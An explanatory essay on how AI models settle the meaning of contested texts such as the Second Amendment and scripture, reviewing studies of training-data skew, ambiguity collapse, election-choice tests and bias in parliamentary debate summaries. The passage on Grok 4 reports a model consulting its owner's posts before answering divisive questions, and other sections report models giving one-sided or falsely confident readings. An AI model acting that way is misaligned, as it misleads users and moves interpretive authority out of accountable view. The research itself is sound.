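# Whose Interpretation AI Models Give of Contested Texts

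## What makes a text contested, and what it means to give a reading

People use AI models like ChatGPT to summarise, classify and explain texts whose meaning is disputed, such as scripture, constitutions, political speeches and accounts of history. A contested text is one that informed readers interpret in incompatible ways, each for reasons that the others take seriously. A reading is one of these interpretations, covering what the text and its key words mean and what follows from it. A model has to interpret a contested text in order to summarise, classify or explain it. When the prompt does not specify an interpretation, the one the model gives is its default reading, and the answer often does not indicate that there are others.

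### The Second Amendment

The Second Amendment to the US Constitution, which dates from 1791, is a single sentence: "A well regulated Militia, being necessary to the security of a free State ..." Lawyers and historians disagree about how the militia clause relates to the rest. Some hold that the amendment protects an individual right to own and carry weapons, for self-defence among other purposes. Others hold that the right depends on service in a militia, the part-time citizen force that the states then relied on.

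GPO (2017), the US Government Publishing Office's annotated Constitution, traces the split over the Second Amendment to emphasis, with supporters of the militia reading stressing the opening clause and supporters of the individual reading stressing the rest. It also lists scholarship in which the same historical, linguistic and legal background leads to "strikingly different conclusions". In a later dissertation, *The Second Amendment and the Constitutional Right to Self-Defense*, William Merkel argues that the right as originally understood depended on service in the lawfully established militia. By contrast, David Hardy argues in a 2011 article, included in Georgetown Law's annotated list of scholarship, *Related Citations*, that Americans accepted the individual reading for most of their history and that the militia-only reading rose to prominence in the 1940s.

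US courts now follow *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), in which five of the nine Supreme Court justices adopted the individual reading. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion divided the sentence into a prefatory clause, which announces a purpose, and an operative clause, which contains the right. Scalia wrote that the preface does not grammatically limit the right, but that a preface can clear up an ambiguity. His example was an invented law that cites the separation of church and state and then bars the teachings of "canons" from jurisprudence. "Canons" could mean rules of interpretation or clergymen, and the preface shows that it means clergymen. Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, took the prefatory militia clause to set the scope of the right.

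Suppose someone pastes the amendment into a chat and asks for a one-line summary. "It protects the people's right to own weapons" leaves out the militia, which is reasonable only if the militia clause does not limit the right. "It protects the right to bear arms in a militia" assumes that the clause does limit it. A model could write that the amendment protects a right to bear arms whose link to militia service is disputed. That is probably the fairest one-line summary, but it partly describes a disagreement among the amendment's readers.

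A yes/no label records less of a reading. One example is the question "Does the amendment protect an individual right?" In a 2004 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US executive branch on the law, distinguished three positions: a right of individuals, a collective right that only a state can invoke, and a "quasi-collective" right that belongs only to people serving in organised militia units. The office chose the first. But "yes" is also a defensible label for the quasi-collective view, because under that view a single militia member can still go to court. Stevens's dissent accepted that individuals could enforce the right and disputed only its scope. Whether Scalia and Stevens get the same label therefore depends on what the question's writer meant by "individual right", and the label records none of these distinctions.

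An explanation of the Second Amendment can include both readings, but it still has to explain why the militia clause is there. One theory is that the clause states one purpose of the right, and a rival theory is that it defines who has the right. The model also has to decide what the user is asking for. If it answers "an individual right", it may be describing current US law correctly while the user takes the answer as the plain meaning of the words.

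### Ambiguity, vagueness and contested concepts

Some of these difficulties come from ambiguity and some from vagueness, a standard distinction that Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. An ambiguous term has several discrete meanings. "Harmful", for example, can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague term has one meaning with an uncertain boundary, such as "tall", since there is no height at which a person becomes tall. A word can be both ambiguous and vague. Even after a reader has settled that "harmful" means emotionally harmful, it may be unclear whether some cases count.

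In the Second Amendment, "bear Arms" is ambiguous because it can mean carrying weapons or serving as a soldier. "Arms" is vague because a musket clearly counts, but a stun gun or a machine gun is open to argument. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion addressed only the ambiguity. The office chose the individual reading and declined to consider the contours of the right. A model can handle ambiguity by listing the candidate meanings. A vague term has no such list, so the most a model can do is identify the clear cases and admit that others are borderline.

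Gur-Arieh and colleagues are concerned with ambiguity collapse, in which a model picks one of several legitimate meanings without the human debate that would normally settle the question. They leave aside words that have several dictionary senses but only one that fits the context, such as "arms" in the Second Amendment, which means weapons rather than limbs.

Debate does not settle what some words mean either. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described such words, including art, democracy and social justice, in a 1956 paper, *Essentially Contested Concepts*. On Gallie's account, such a concept names an achievement that people value. The achievement is complex, so people can rank its parts differently, and new circumstances can change what counts as an instance of it. Each party knows that others dispute its use of the word, but all trace their use to a common exemplar, much as rival churches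 claim descent from the first Christians. Gallie added that this competition may keep the original achievement alive or improve on it. If so, the fact that the dispute continues is not evidence that anyone is confused.

The dispute over the Second Amendment fits this account only in part. Much of it concerns grammar and eighteenth-century usage, and new historical evidence could shift it. The word "cruel" in the Eighth Amendment, which forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", fits better. A reader could know everything about how people used the word in 1791 and still have to decide whether it covers only the punishments they thought cruel or whatever punishments are in fact cruel. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that anyone who fixes the meaning of a term like this claims authority over it and pushes rival readings aside. Judges and journalists who do this have to give reasons, and the public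 can hold them to account, but when a model does it, no identifiable person is responsible for the choice.

### What readers bring, and what the text fixes

Hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, grew out of the study of the Bible and the Greek and Latin classics. Razeghi (2026) recounts in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* that its early practitioners wanted a method for recovering an author's intent or securing a fixed meaning. Friedrich Schleiermacher, who turned their rules into a general theory in the early nineteenth century, combined close study of a text's language and genre with an imaginative reconstruction of what its author was thinking.

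Hans-Georg Gadamer doubted that a reader could step out of the present in this way. In *Truth and Method* (1960) he argued that everyone comes to a text with prior judgments from their language, upbringing and tradition, and that without these they would understand nothing. Translators render his word for such a judgment, *Vorurteil*, as "prejudice", but a *Vorurteil* can be true or false. The reader guesses at the meaning of the whole, meets a part that does not fit, and revises the guess. For example, a present-day American may take "Militia" to mean a private armed group, while the majority in *Heller* took it to mean all able-bodied men. A reader who learns this has to reread the sentence, and may well change their view of who "the people" are.

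None of this obviously applies to a language model. Razeghi reserves understanding in Gadamer's sense for people, who have a place in history and can answer for their interpretations. On this view, a model's output is a candidate reading that a person adopts or rejects. The training data, the prompt and any retrieved documents still constrain that output.

The literary theorist Stanley Fish went further than Gadamer, arguing that readers belong to interpretive communities, groups that share ways of reading, and that these shared habits produce the meanings readers believe they find on the page. In the best-known illustration, Fish left a reading assignment, a column of linguists' surnames, on the blackboard and told the next class, which was studying seventeenth-century religious poetry, that it was a poem. The students interpreted it without difficulty, connecting "Jacobs" with Jacob's ladder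 and "Rosenbaum", German for rose tree, with the Virgin Mary. The anecdote shows that trained readers can find a lot of meaning in very little text. It is weaker evidence that texts impose no limits on interpretation, because Fish had misled the class about what it was reading.

E. D. Hirsch defended the older view in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967), which holds that a text means what its author meant by it and that this meaning does not change. The text's significance does change, by which Hirsch meant the relation between that meaning and a later reader's concerns. Hirsch's main argument was that without a fixed meaning no reading could be mistaken, and scholars who disagreed would merely be discussing different things. Lawyers who share this outlook often hold that a provision means what informed members of the public, rather than its authors, took it to mean when it became law. The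 majority and the dissent in *Heller* both argued from original meaning, each believing that the sentence has a fixed meaning and that the other side had misread it.

So a text can have one correct reading and still be contested, because readers may lack the evidence to agree on it. If Hirsch is right, a good answer from a model gives the reading with the best evidence, at a suitable level of confidence, and giving equal space to a weak rival is misleading. If Fish is right, an answer that does not name its interpretive community leaves out what makes it correct. The two views are closer on plain errors, and neither justifies a model in treating every interpretation as equally good. Taking "Arms" to mean limbs, for example, fails for Hirsch because nobody in 1791 meant that, and for Fish because no community of readers would accept it.

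### Opinions, readings and reports of readings

An AI model's opinion on an issue, its own reading of a text, and its report of how other people read that text are separate things, and studying each requires different evidence. Much research on bias in AI models is about their opinions, and readers can easily mistake its findings for findings about how models interpret texts.

| What the model gives | Example question | Studies that bear on it |
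|---|---|---|
| An opinion on an issue | Should people be free to carry handguns? | Researchers put survey questions to models and compare the answers with those of human groups |
| Its own reading of a text | What right does the Second Amendment protect? | Researchers give models a text to summarise, label or explain, and compare the result with the readings that experts defend |
| A report of others' readings | How did the dissenters in *Heller* read it? | Researchers check the report against what the named readers wrote, or against surveys of readers |

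People often separate their opinion of what the law should be from their reading of what it means. Stevens's 2008 dissent was an argument about the meaning of the Second Amendment. In 2018 he gave his opinion of what the law should be when he publicly called for a constitutional amendment to repeal it, according to Teaching American History's *District of Columbia v. Heller*, a teaching edition of the case. In a 1989 article, *The Embarrassing Second Amendment*, the liberal law professor Sanford Levinson told colleagues who favoured gun control that the individual-right reading had more support than they liked to admit. A survey of a model's views on guns is therefore poor evidence of how it reads the amendment. Those views may influence its reading, but researchers can establish that only by giving the model the text.

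A 2026 project studied when AI models bring up religion, which is a separate matter from how they explain a disputed verse. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that researchers from Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities put 150 questions on subjects such as grief, marriage and addiction to 27 language models. They also asked 1,125 US adults whether they would expect religion to come up in answers to ethical and personal questions. The researchers think a model should recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. The same model may be better or worse at explaining a disputed verse than at judging when to bring up religion.

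Giving a reading is only slightly different from reporting one. "According to the majority in *Heller*, the amendment protects an individual right" is a report, and anyone can check it against the opinion. If a model drops the attribution, as it can easily do in a short summary, the sentence becomes the model's own reading.

### How often people ask

ChatGPT received about 70 million requests a week about religion between September 2025 and September 2026, according to an OpenAI analysis reported in The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). Some 22 million of these were about studying religious texts. Another 16 million concerned religious practices and holidays, and a similar number concerned beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. About 45% of the religious requests were about Islam and 34% about Christianity, with Hinduism at 4%, Judaism at 2% and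 Buddhism at 1%. Around half of the requests about Christianity were about passages of scripture, as Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* also reports. That works out at roughly 12 million requests a week about the Bible.

Not all of these passages are in dispute, and many users presumably want a date or a translation. But the count covers only one company's product and leaves out constitutions, speeches and history. It also depends on how OpenAI sorted the requests. In *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, an article for a modern Pagan news site, Tejeda y Moreno (2026) asks how the company recognises and counts requests about minority faiths.

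OpenAI's researchers wrote that AI "is not — and should not become — an arbiter of religious truth", and that people ask ChatGPT to explain difficult passages and to find commentaries from scholars within their own tradition. Finding a commentary can mean just reporting what others think, but explaining a difficult passage usually means choosing a reading, whether or not the company wants its model to be an arbiter.

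## How a model comes to give one reading

A model's default reading can form at several stages, from training to the final answer. The text a model learns from favours some readings over others, later training favours a certain style of answer, the user's request leaves things out, and the software around the model may accept only one label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues list similar pressures in their account of ambiguity collapse. Their paper is conceptual and relies on other people's experiments, which support some of these pressures much better than others.

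### The training text

In pre-training, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Wordings common in the collection become more probable in the model's output. Suppose that 60% of the passages explaining the Second Amendment present it as an individual right. A model that reproduced those proportions exactly would give about 60 users in a hundred only that reading. Developers often set models to favour the likelier words, so a model can end up nearly always giving a reading that had only a modest majority in the training text.

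The best measurements of such imbalances concern politics. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined six datasets used to train OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three models with public training data. They took between about 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset and used two language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the four pre-training datasets, an average of 5.4% of documents leaned left or right, and there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The real imbalance may be larger, because the labelling models missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones in validation tests.

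The researchers then compared the training documents with the models' answers to policy questions. They gave the models 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites, such as a proposal for free childcare three days a week, and collected 2,160 answers to each across different wordings. From these they scored how consistently a model's answers supported or opposed each of eight broad policies. They gave the training documents a similar score, (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents supporting a policy and O the number opposing it. With 300 documents in favour and 100 against, for example, the score is 0.5. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. For Pythia the correlation was only 0.66, which was not statistically significant.

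These correlations are strong, but each is based on only eight policies. The pre-training datasets also resemble each other, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their scores, so a model's opinions would probably match another model's training data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say they have not shown causation. That would require altering the data, retraining the model and checking whether its opinions changed.

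The study is also only indirect evidence about readings, because it sorts documents by political leaning rather than by interpretive tradition. A count of Sunni and Shia commentaries, or of originalist legal writing and its rivals, would be more direct evidence. The overall ratio could also mislead about a particular text. Gun laws and Christianity were among the topics typical of the right-leaning documents, so a collection that leans left as a whole might still contain mostly right-leaning writing about the Second Amendment.

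### What post-training rewards

After pre-training, developers turn the model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In preference training, people or other models pick the better of two answers, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like the one they picked.

Ceron and colleagues examined two post-training datasets, both from OLMo 3. On average, 2.46% of the documents in them were political, a smaller share than in the pre-training data. The political material leaned further left, by 6.28 to one in the fine-tuning data and 4.46 to one in the preference data. But OLMo 3's opinions already leaned left before any post-training, so post-training seems to have strengthened an existing tendency in this one family of models.

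Gur-Arieh and colleagues focus more on the style of answers. They argue that post-training pushes models towards a single confident interpretation and penalises hedging. A rater might, for example, compare "The amendment protects an individual right to bear arms" with a longer answer that sets out two readings without choosing between them. If raters usually prefer the short answer, the model will learn to write answers like it.

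Some experiments support this. Jixuan Leng and colleagues, in a 2024 paper that Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite, found that the reward models used in preference training tend to give confident answers higher scores, whatever their quality. Sonia Murthy, Tomer Ullman and Jennifer Hu reported in 2025 that alignment, the part of post-training meant to make models helpful and safe, reduces the diversity of models' concepts. Neither result is directly about contested texts. A model can say with complete confidence that a verse has three readings, so overconfidence and silence about alternatives are separate faults. It is plausible that the first leads to the second, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue for this link rather than test it.

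### What the request leaves out

No request specifies everything. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of someone who asks an image generator for "a woman in a kitchen" without specifying the woman's age or race, or the style of the kitchen. The picture must have all of these, so the model fills them in from patterns in its training data. Similarly, a person who asks what the Second Amendment means has not said whether they want current law, the original meaning or the history of the dispute. Unlike a picture, a written answer can leave such a question open, or the model can ask the user about it. The researchers think the chat format does not encourage this because people have come to expect one finished answer to each question.

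A model's reading may also come from sources other than its training data. Many chatbots search the web before answering, and most receive instructions from the developer that the user never sees. A test by the research group Convovo in October 2026 shows how much this can matter. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the researchers asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 US races, three times per race. The models had web search on and were told to give a single name. Among the answers that named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat about 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican about 92% of the time.

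The researchers also tested the models on 30 races with search turned off, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of them. Grok declined to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who worked on the study, concluded that GPT's choice is largely fixed in its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds. Begeek adds that a request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens, possibly instructions, that the researchers could neither see nor remove.

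A larger follow-up covered all 479 races with search off. Grok refused all three times in 441 of them, and GPT did so in 43. But this version also listed the candidates' names and parties, as 林 points out, so it does not isolate the effect of search. Choosing a candidate is also very different from interpreting a text. Still, two models can be equally one-sided for different reasons. If the same holds for readings, better search results might change one model's default reading of a verse but not another's.

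### When the answer must be a single label

In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue so that it could comply with a state law against library books that depict "sex acts". Gur-Arieh and colleagues ask how such a system should treat the Bible, which has passages that allude to sex acts, though whether they depict them is debatable. A "yes" or "no" gives no sign that the case was borderline. The ambiguity is almost certainly lost because the format allows only those two answers. Content moderation systems force the same kind of choice.

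The format also affects which tendencies researchers find. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study in which six models wrote more than 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues, covering 77 kinds of writing task, from analyses to opinion pieces. GPT's texts were mostly neutral and balanced. This is very different from a model picking the Democrat 97% of the time, though the countries and questions differed as well as the format.

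Even when a model is free to write at length, it may give only one side. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), a Washington Post test of answers to political questions, found that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question, while Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers.

### Ambiguity collapse and its harms

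Settling the meaning of ambiguous words is a special problem when a model does it, even though people do it all the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that enormous numbers of people ask the same few systems, so any tendency in how a model reads a word is repeated on a large scale. They also think people are more likely to see a friend's answer as open to argument and a model's fluent answer as final.

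Their paper lists the harms that may follow. The simplest is loss of alternatives, in which the user never learns that other reasonable interpretations exist. Someone who asks what "privacy" means might hear only that it is control over one's personal information. Others define it as freedom from surveillance, or as information flowing in ways that suit the setting where people shared it. Each definition leads to different conclusions about, for example, a shop's cameras.

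"Normative smuggling" means presenting a value judgment as a description. In one experiment, researchers prompted models to give "unbiased" answers, and the models consistently ignored differences between groups. Some conceptions of fairness require attention to those differences. The answers therefore favored one side of a dispute about fairness, but a user would see only that they were labelled unbiased.

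Displacement of authority occurs when the power to settle a text's meaning passes to the companies that design and deploy models. This happens when judges ask a chatbot for the ordinary meaning of a word in a statute. Grok 4 is a more extreme example.

Two further harms build up over time. Lock-in occurs when one early interpretation becomes the standard because later work reuses it. If a model translates a deliberately ambiguous line of poetry unambiguously and later editions copy the translation, their readers may never learn that the original was ambiguous. Uniformity, which the paper calls monoculture, occurs when different models all settle a question the same way. The paper's example is a study in which models asked for prominent figures in various fields kept naming the same few people, whatever the language of the question. Ceron and colleagues found that the pre-training datasets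 they compared closely resemble one another, which suggests one reason why models from different developers might agree.

Models do not always agree, though. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which several models judged the same scenarios against written principles, and in 85% of the scenarios the models disagreed about what would benefit humanity. They regard this disagreement as ambiguity collapse too, because each model still made a choice that nobody reviewed. This is consistent with their definition, but it means that researchers cannot tell whether collapse has occurred only from whether models agree. They have to check whether each answer acknowledged the other readings.

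The paper concedes that models often have to select one interpretation to be useful. Someone translating a contract needs one translation, and a user who asks for one sentence does not want five. The paper treats ambiguity collapse as a concern only where it leads to one of the harms in its catalogue. This is sensible, but it leaves a lot to prove. The examples show models settling on one meaning, but several of the harms, such as people losing their tolerance for ambiguity, remain predictions.

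### How many meanings of "democracy"?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' main evidence for loss of alternatives is a study that, by their account, shows models giving only a small set of generic descriptions of "democracy" and "free speech". They cite it under an earlier title. In the current version, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), Wright, Masud and colleagues tested 27 models on 155 topics, including general subjects as well as people and events from 12 countries. They put each topic into 200 prompts such as "write me an essay about democracy", which produced 1.7 million responses. They then used a language model to split the responses into 70 million claims, and software to group claims that meant the same thing.

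To measure variety, the researchers borrowed a formula that ecologists use to count species, Hill-Shannon diversity:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. A model that makes four different claims equally often scores 4. If one claim makes up 85% of the output and the other three make up 5% each, the score falls to about 1.8.

All 27 models scored below a simple web search. The top 40 Google results for each topic averaged 3,110, while GPT-5, the best of the models, averaged 2,621. Giving models web pages raised their scores considerably. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more, but newer models in most families made more varied claims than their predecessors. The researchers also compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia. For five of the countries, the claims matched the English pages significantly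 better than the pages in the local language, and for none did they match the local-language pages significantly better.

The study supports a general worry about narrowness, but it offers much less evidence about "democracy" and "free speech" than the citation implies. The two terms appear as illustrations, alongside the Berlin Wall and K-pop, in a chart of the five most common claims on each topic. These claims were broad, and the fifth was about half as frequent as the first. Wright and colleagues counted claims rather than definitions, so a false statement, or one about where democracy began, adds to the score just as a rival definition would.

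Their score also pools the answers to all 200 prompts, whereas a user normally sees one. A model could score well by giving a different definition of democracy each time and never mentioning the others, while a model that listed the same three definitions in every answer could score badly, even though its users would be better informed about the dispute. More recently, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) came closer to the question in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* by examining the range of valid answers and explanations that models give. In the two domains they tested, leading models often reduced a large set of valid answers to a small, standard subset.

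### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's posts

In July 2025 users discovered that Grok 4, a new model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on divisive subjects. The data scientist Jeremy Howard noticed it first, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers find Grok 4 checking Elon Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions*. Howard asked Grok which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and told it to reply in one word. Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages, then answered "Israel".

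In *Grok*, the programmer Willison (2025) reports getting the same result on the first attempt. The model's reasoning log showed that it had searched X, Musk's social network, for his posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. But the behaviour was inconsistent. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "Who do you support" to "Who should one support", Grok ignored the demand for one word and wrote a long comparison of the arguments on each side.

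xAI had instructed the model to look for sources representing all parties to a controversy, and the instructions did not mention Musk. Willison guessed that the model, when asked for an opinion, reasoned from knowing that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. The company confirmed this on 15 July, explaining that Grok had been trying to align itself with what xAI or Musk might have said. As far as anyone outside xAI can tell, nobody ordered the model to defer to Musk.

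The episode is mainly about opinions, but one detail comes closest to interpretation. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the model also searched for Musk's views when users asked about the First Amendment. If those searches shaped its explanation of the amendment, the model's reading of a constitutional text came from one person's views. Users could also see where the answer came from, which is unusual because there is no such log when a model absorbs a reading from its training text.

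xAI changed the model's instructions in two steps. By 13 July it had added a note that relying on its developers' public statements was not the right policy for a "truth-seeking AI", and it promised a fix to the underlying model. The change it announced two days later was again to the instructions. Answers now had to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. If a user asked for its preferences, the model was to give its "own reasoned perspective". This rules out one source for the answer, but still asks for a single view, which the model has to form from its training and whatever else it finds.

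Later tests do not suggest that Grok simply repeats its owner's views. In the Washington Post's June 2026 test, Schaul found that it cited left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones on average. The Swedish study, by contrast, found that it differed greatly from the other five models on migration, crime and gender. In Convovo's election test, 41% of its answers cited X and 39% cited a conservative Christian voter guide. But *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models read about that year's Senate races and found that Grok relied heavily on the New York Times.

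## Summaries of political debate and news

Summaries of political texts can favor one side in two ways. They can leave out some speakers or positions more often than others (inclusion bias), or they can word what they keep so that one side looks better (framing). Suppose a parliament debates a ban on short flights. Half the speakers support the ban because it would cut emissions, and the other half oppose it because they fear regional airports would lose jobs. "Members backed the ban as a way to cut emissions" leaves out the opponents. "Members weighed urgent climate action against the airports' complaints about jobs" includes both sides, but the words "urgent" and "complaints" favor the ban's supporters.

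Inclusion bias is easier to measure than framing, because researchers can check whether each speaker's argument appears in the summary, while framing requires a judgement about wording. The two overlap, since leaving out a fact changes how readers understand the rest, and some researchers count selective omission as a kind of framing.

### Which speakers reach the summary

The most detailed evidence on inclusion bias comes from European Parliament debates. In *Identifying Algorithmic and Domain-Specific Bias in Parliamentary Debate Summarisation*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had models summarise plenary debates and scored each summary separately for every speaker. The first version of the study used four models and 93 debates, with 2,976 speeches by 719 speakers. An expanded version from April 2026 used five models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, on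 50 debates, and also examined the language each person spoke.

A model first reduces each speech to a form with fixed headings, such as issue, position, argument and proposal, and then writes a summary of the whole debate from these forms. To score the summary, the researchers give a second model only the summary and a speaker's name, ask it to reconstruct what that person said, and compare the result with the original. If the summary ignored the speaker, the reconstruction is empty and the score is close to zero. The score is also low if the summary credited the speaker's argument to someone else, an error that is easy to miss when comparing the whole summary with the whole debate.

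To compare the texts, the researchers used BERTScore, which matches each word in one text with the word closest in meaning in the other. Recall measures how much of the speech's content appears in the reconstruction, and precision measures how much of the reconstruction is supported by the speech. The scores are not proportions, so 0.25 does not mean that a quarter of the speech was preserved. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) tested BERTScore on 370 summaries that they had assembled from known key points. When they compared two summaries, recall was higher for the more complete one about 82% of the time, and precision was higher for the more faithful one about 66% of the time. BERTScore is therefore more reliable for detecting omissions than distortions.

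### Speaking order

The biggest gaps depended on when a person spoke. In the first version, Cunningham and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's scores:

ln(μ / (1 − μ)) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

Here μ is the expected score and x is the speaker's place in the debate, from 0 for the first to 1 for the last. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the three coefficients were −0.700, −1.934 and 1.407, which give an expected score of 0.33 for the first speaker and 0.21 for a speaker in the middle, a drop of more than a third.

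The researchers tried several ways to close the gap. One was to instruct the model to "give equal attention to all speakers in your summary". Another was to have it summarise the issues, positions, arguments and proposals separately, then combine these summaries. The table shows the expected scores, calculated from the published coefficients, for the first speaker, a middle speaker and the last speaker.

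| Model | Single pass | Equal-attention instruction | In stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.33, 0.21, 0.23 | 0.37, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.26, 0.20, 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.25, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.30, 0.29, 0.22 | 0.26, 0.27, 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12, 0.08, 0.22 | 0.11, 0.08, 0.20 | 0.13, 0.14, 0.14 |
| Phi-4 | 0.15, 0.08, 0.32 | 0.16, 0.09, 0.33 | 0.12, 0.13, 0.12 |

The instruction made almost no difference with the two small models. With Claude, it helped only the early speakers, who were already ahead, so the gap grew. GPT-4.1 was a partial exception: the middle speakers gained a lot, but the last speakers still trailed. The researchers concluded that the instruction did not reliably reduce the bias.

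Summarising in stages worked better, and in the expanded version it flattened the curve for all five models. But this did not always help the neglected speakers in the middle. They benefited with GPT-4.1, but with Claude Sonnet 3.7 they scored about the same as before, and the gap shrank because early speakers did worse.

Language models often use the beginning and end of a long input better than the middle, and the results fit that pattern. The preference for early speakers may also partly reflect the importance of what they say. In the European Parliament, the political groups' main speakers usually come before ordinary members, so a good summary might reasonably give them more space. But importance cannot fully explain the results, because Mistral and Phi-4 favoured the last speakers in the same debates.

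A specific instruction might work better than a general appeal to fairness. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) prompted models to reason about how often opinions occur in the source material, drawing on research showing that people handle counts better than abstract probabilities. This made opinion summaries fairer, mainly with larger models. However, counting opinions would not necessarily help a parliamentary speaker whose view nobody else shares.

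### Language and party

In the expanded study, summaries less faithfully represented speakers whose speeches were in a language with relatively little text available for training models. This happened whether the model summarised the original speeches or the Parliament's official English translations. The effect was smaller than that of speaking order, and summarising in stages did not remove it.

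Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the official translations may lose information, because translators often work through a third language. Their measure could also cause some of the gap. It compares the reconstruction with the speech in its original language, using software that handles less common languages less well, and the sample had few speeches in those languages. The study therefore does not establish how much of the gap comes from the summarising models.

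After adjusting for speaking order, the researchers found that most of the models covered left-of-centre speeches more completely than other speeches, and this pattern was clearest in the Claude models. In the first version, Claude Sonnet 3.7 represented The Left, a socialist group, more faithfully than the other groups, with the largest gap between it and the nationalist Identity and Democracy group. The study shows the party and language gaps as charts of expected scores rather than as single figures, so they are harder to compare with the speaking-order gap.

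The difference was mainly in recall, meaning the summaries included more of what left-of-centre members said. The precision scores are harder to interpret. If a summary left a speaker out entirely, the researchers scored it 0 for recall but 1 for precision, since it had attributed nothing false to that speaker. A group can therefore look accurately represented partly because the summaries omit its members.

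Summarising in stages did not close the party gap either, and with the smaller models it exposed one. In a single pass, Phi-4 left out so many speakers because of their place in the debate that the researchers could not detect any difference between parties. Its staged summaries covered the debate more evenly, and a gap in favour of left-of-centre parties appeared.

Speech length is the most obvious other explanation for the party gap. Short speeches are easier to cover in full, so left-of-centre members would have higher recall if they spoke more briefly, even if the model treated all parties alike. The regressions adjust for speaking order but not for length. Because every model summarised the same speeches, length alone should have produced similar gaps in all of them. It could still matter more for models that write shorter or more abstract summaries. Speeches with concrete proposals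 may also be easier to summarise than general criticism, and some parties may make more of them than others.

The researchers think the party gap may come from the training data. This is plausible, given the left-leaning datasets that Ceron and colleagues found, but nobody has traced the omission of a particular speech to those data. An experiment could separate the effect of the party's name from the effect of what its members say by attributing the same speech to members of different groups and checking whether its coverage changes.

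### The balance of arguments

A summary can treat speakers equally without treating arguments equally, since ten members may make the same point. In a follow-up, *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) map which arguments support or attack each proposal, both in a debate and in its summary. Each proposal starts with a strength of 0.5, which supporting arguments raise towards 1 and attacking arguments lower towards 0.

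Suppose a proposal has one argument for it and three against, each with a strength of 0.2, the value the researchers use in their examples. Two arguments on the same side combine as a + b − ab, so the three opposing arguments have a joint strength of 0.488. The difference between the sides is 0.288, which lowers the proposal's strength from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.288, or about 0.36. A summary that kept only the supporting argument would give the proposal a strength of 0.60. This would turn net opposition into net support, and the method would flag the summary.

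But a summary that kept only one opposing argument would give 0.40. That figure has the right overall direction and is within the paper's margin of 0.1, so the summary passes both checks, although its readers would never learn that anyone had defended the proposal. One of the paper's own illustrations has this pattern. The researchers also calculate the share of arguments in favour, which would reveal the omission by falling from 0.25 to 0. This simpler figure seems essential for contested proposals, because a summary can leave out the losing side without changing the result of the debate.

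The method depends on identifying the arguments correctly, which is hard even for people. When experts in EU politics labelled pairs of arguments as supporting, attacking or unrelated, they agreed on about 77% of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate model in the comparison, matched their final labels 74% of the time. So far the researchers have applied the method to only three debates, from 2006 to 2008, as a proof of concept.

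### Framing in one sentence

A summary can include the right facts and still push readers towards a particular view of them. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compares a human's and a model's summaries of a BBC article about meat in South Africa. The human reported a study's finding that "donkey, water buffalo and goat meat have been sold as burgers and sausages". The model wrote that South Africa "has been hit by a growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals". "Scandal" is a judgement, and "growing" suggests that things are getting worse. The model's version is more dramatic than the human's, and less informative because it doesn't mention the study or name the animals.

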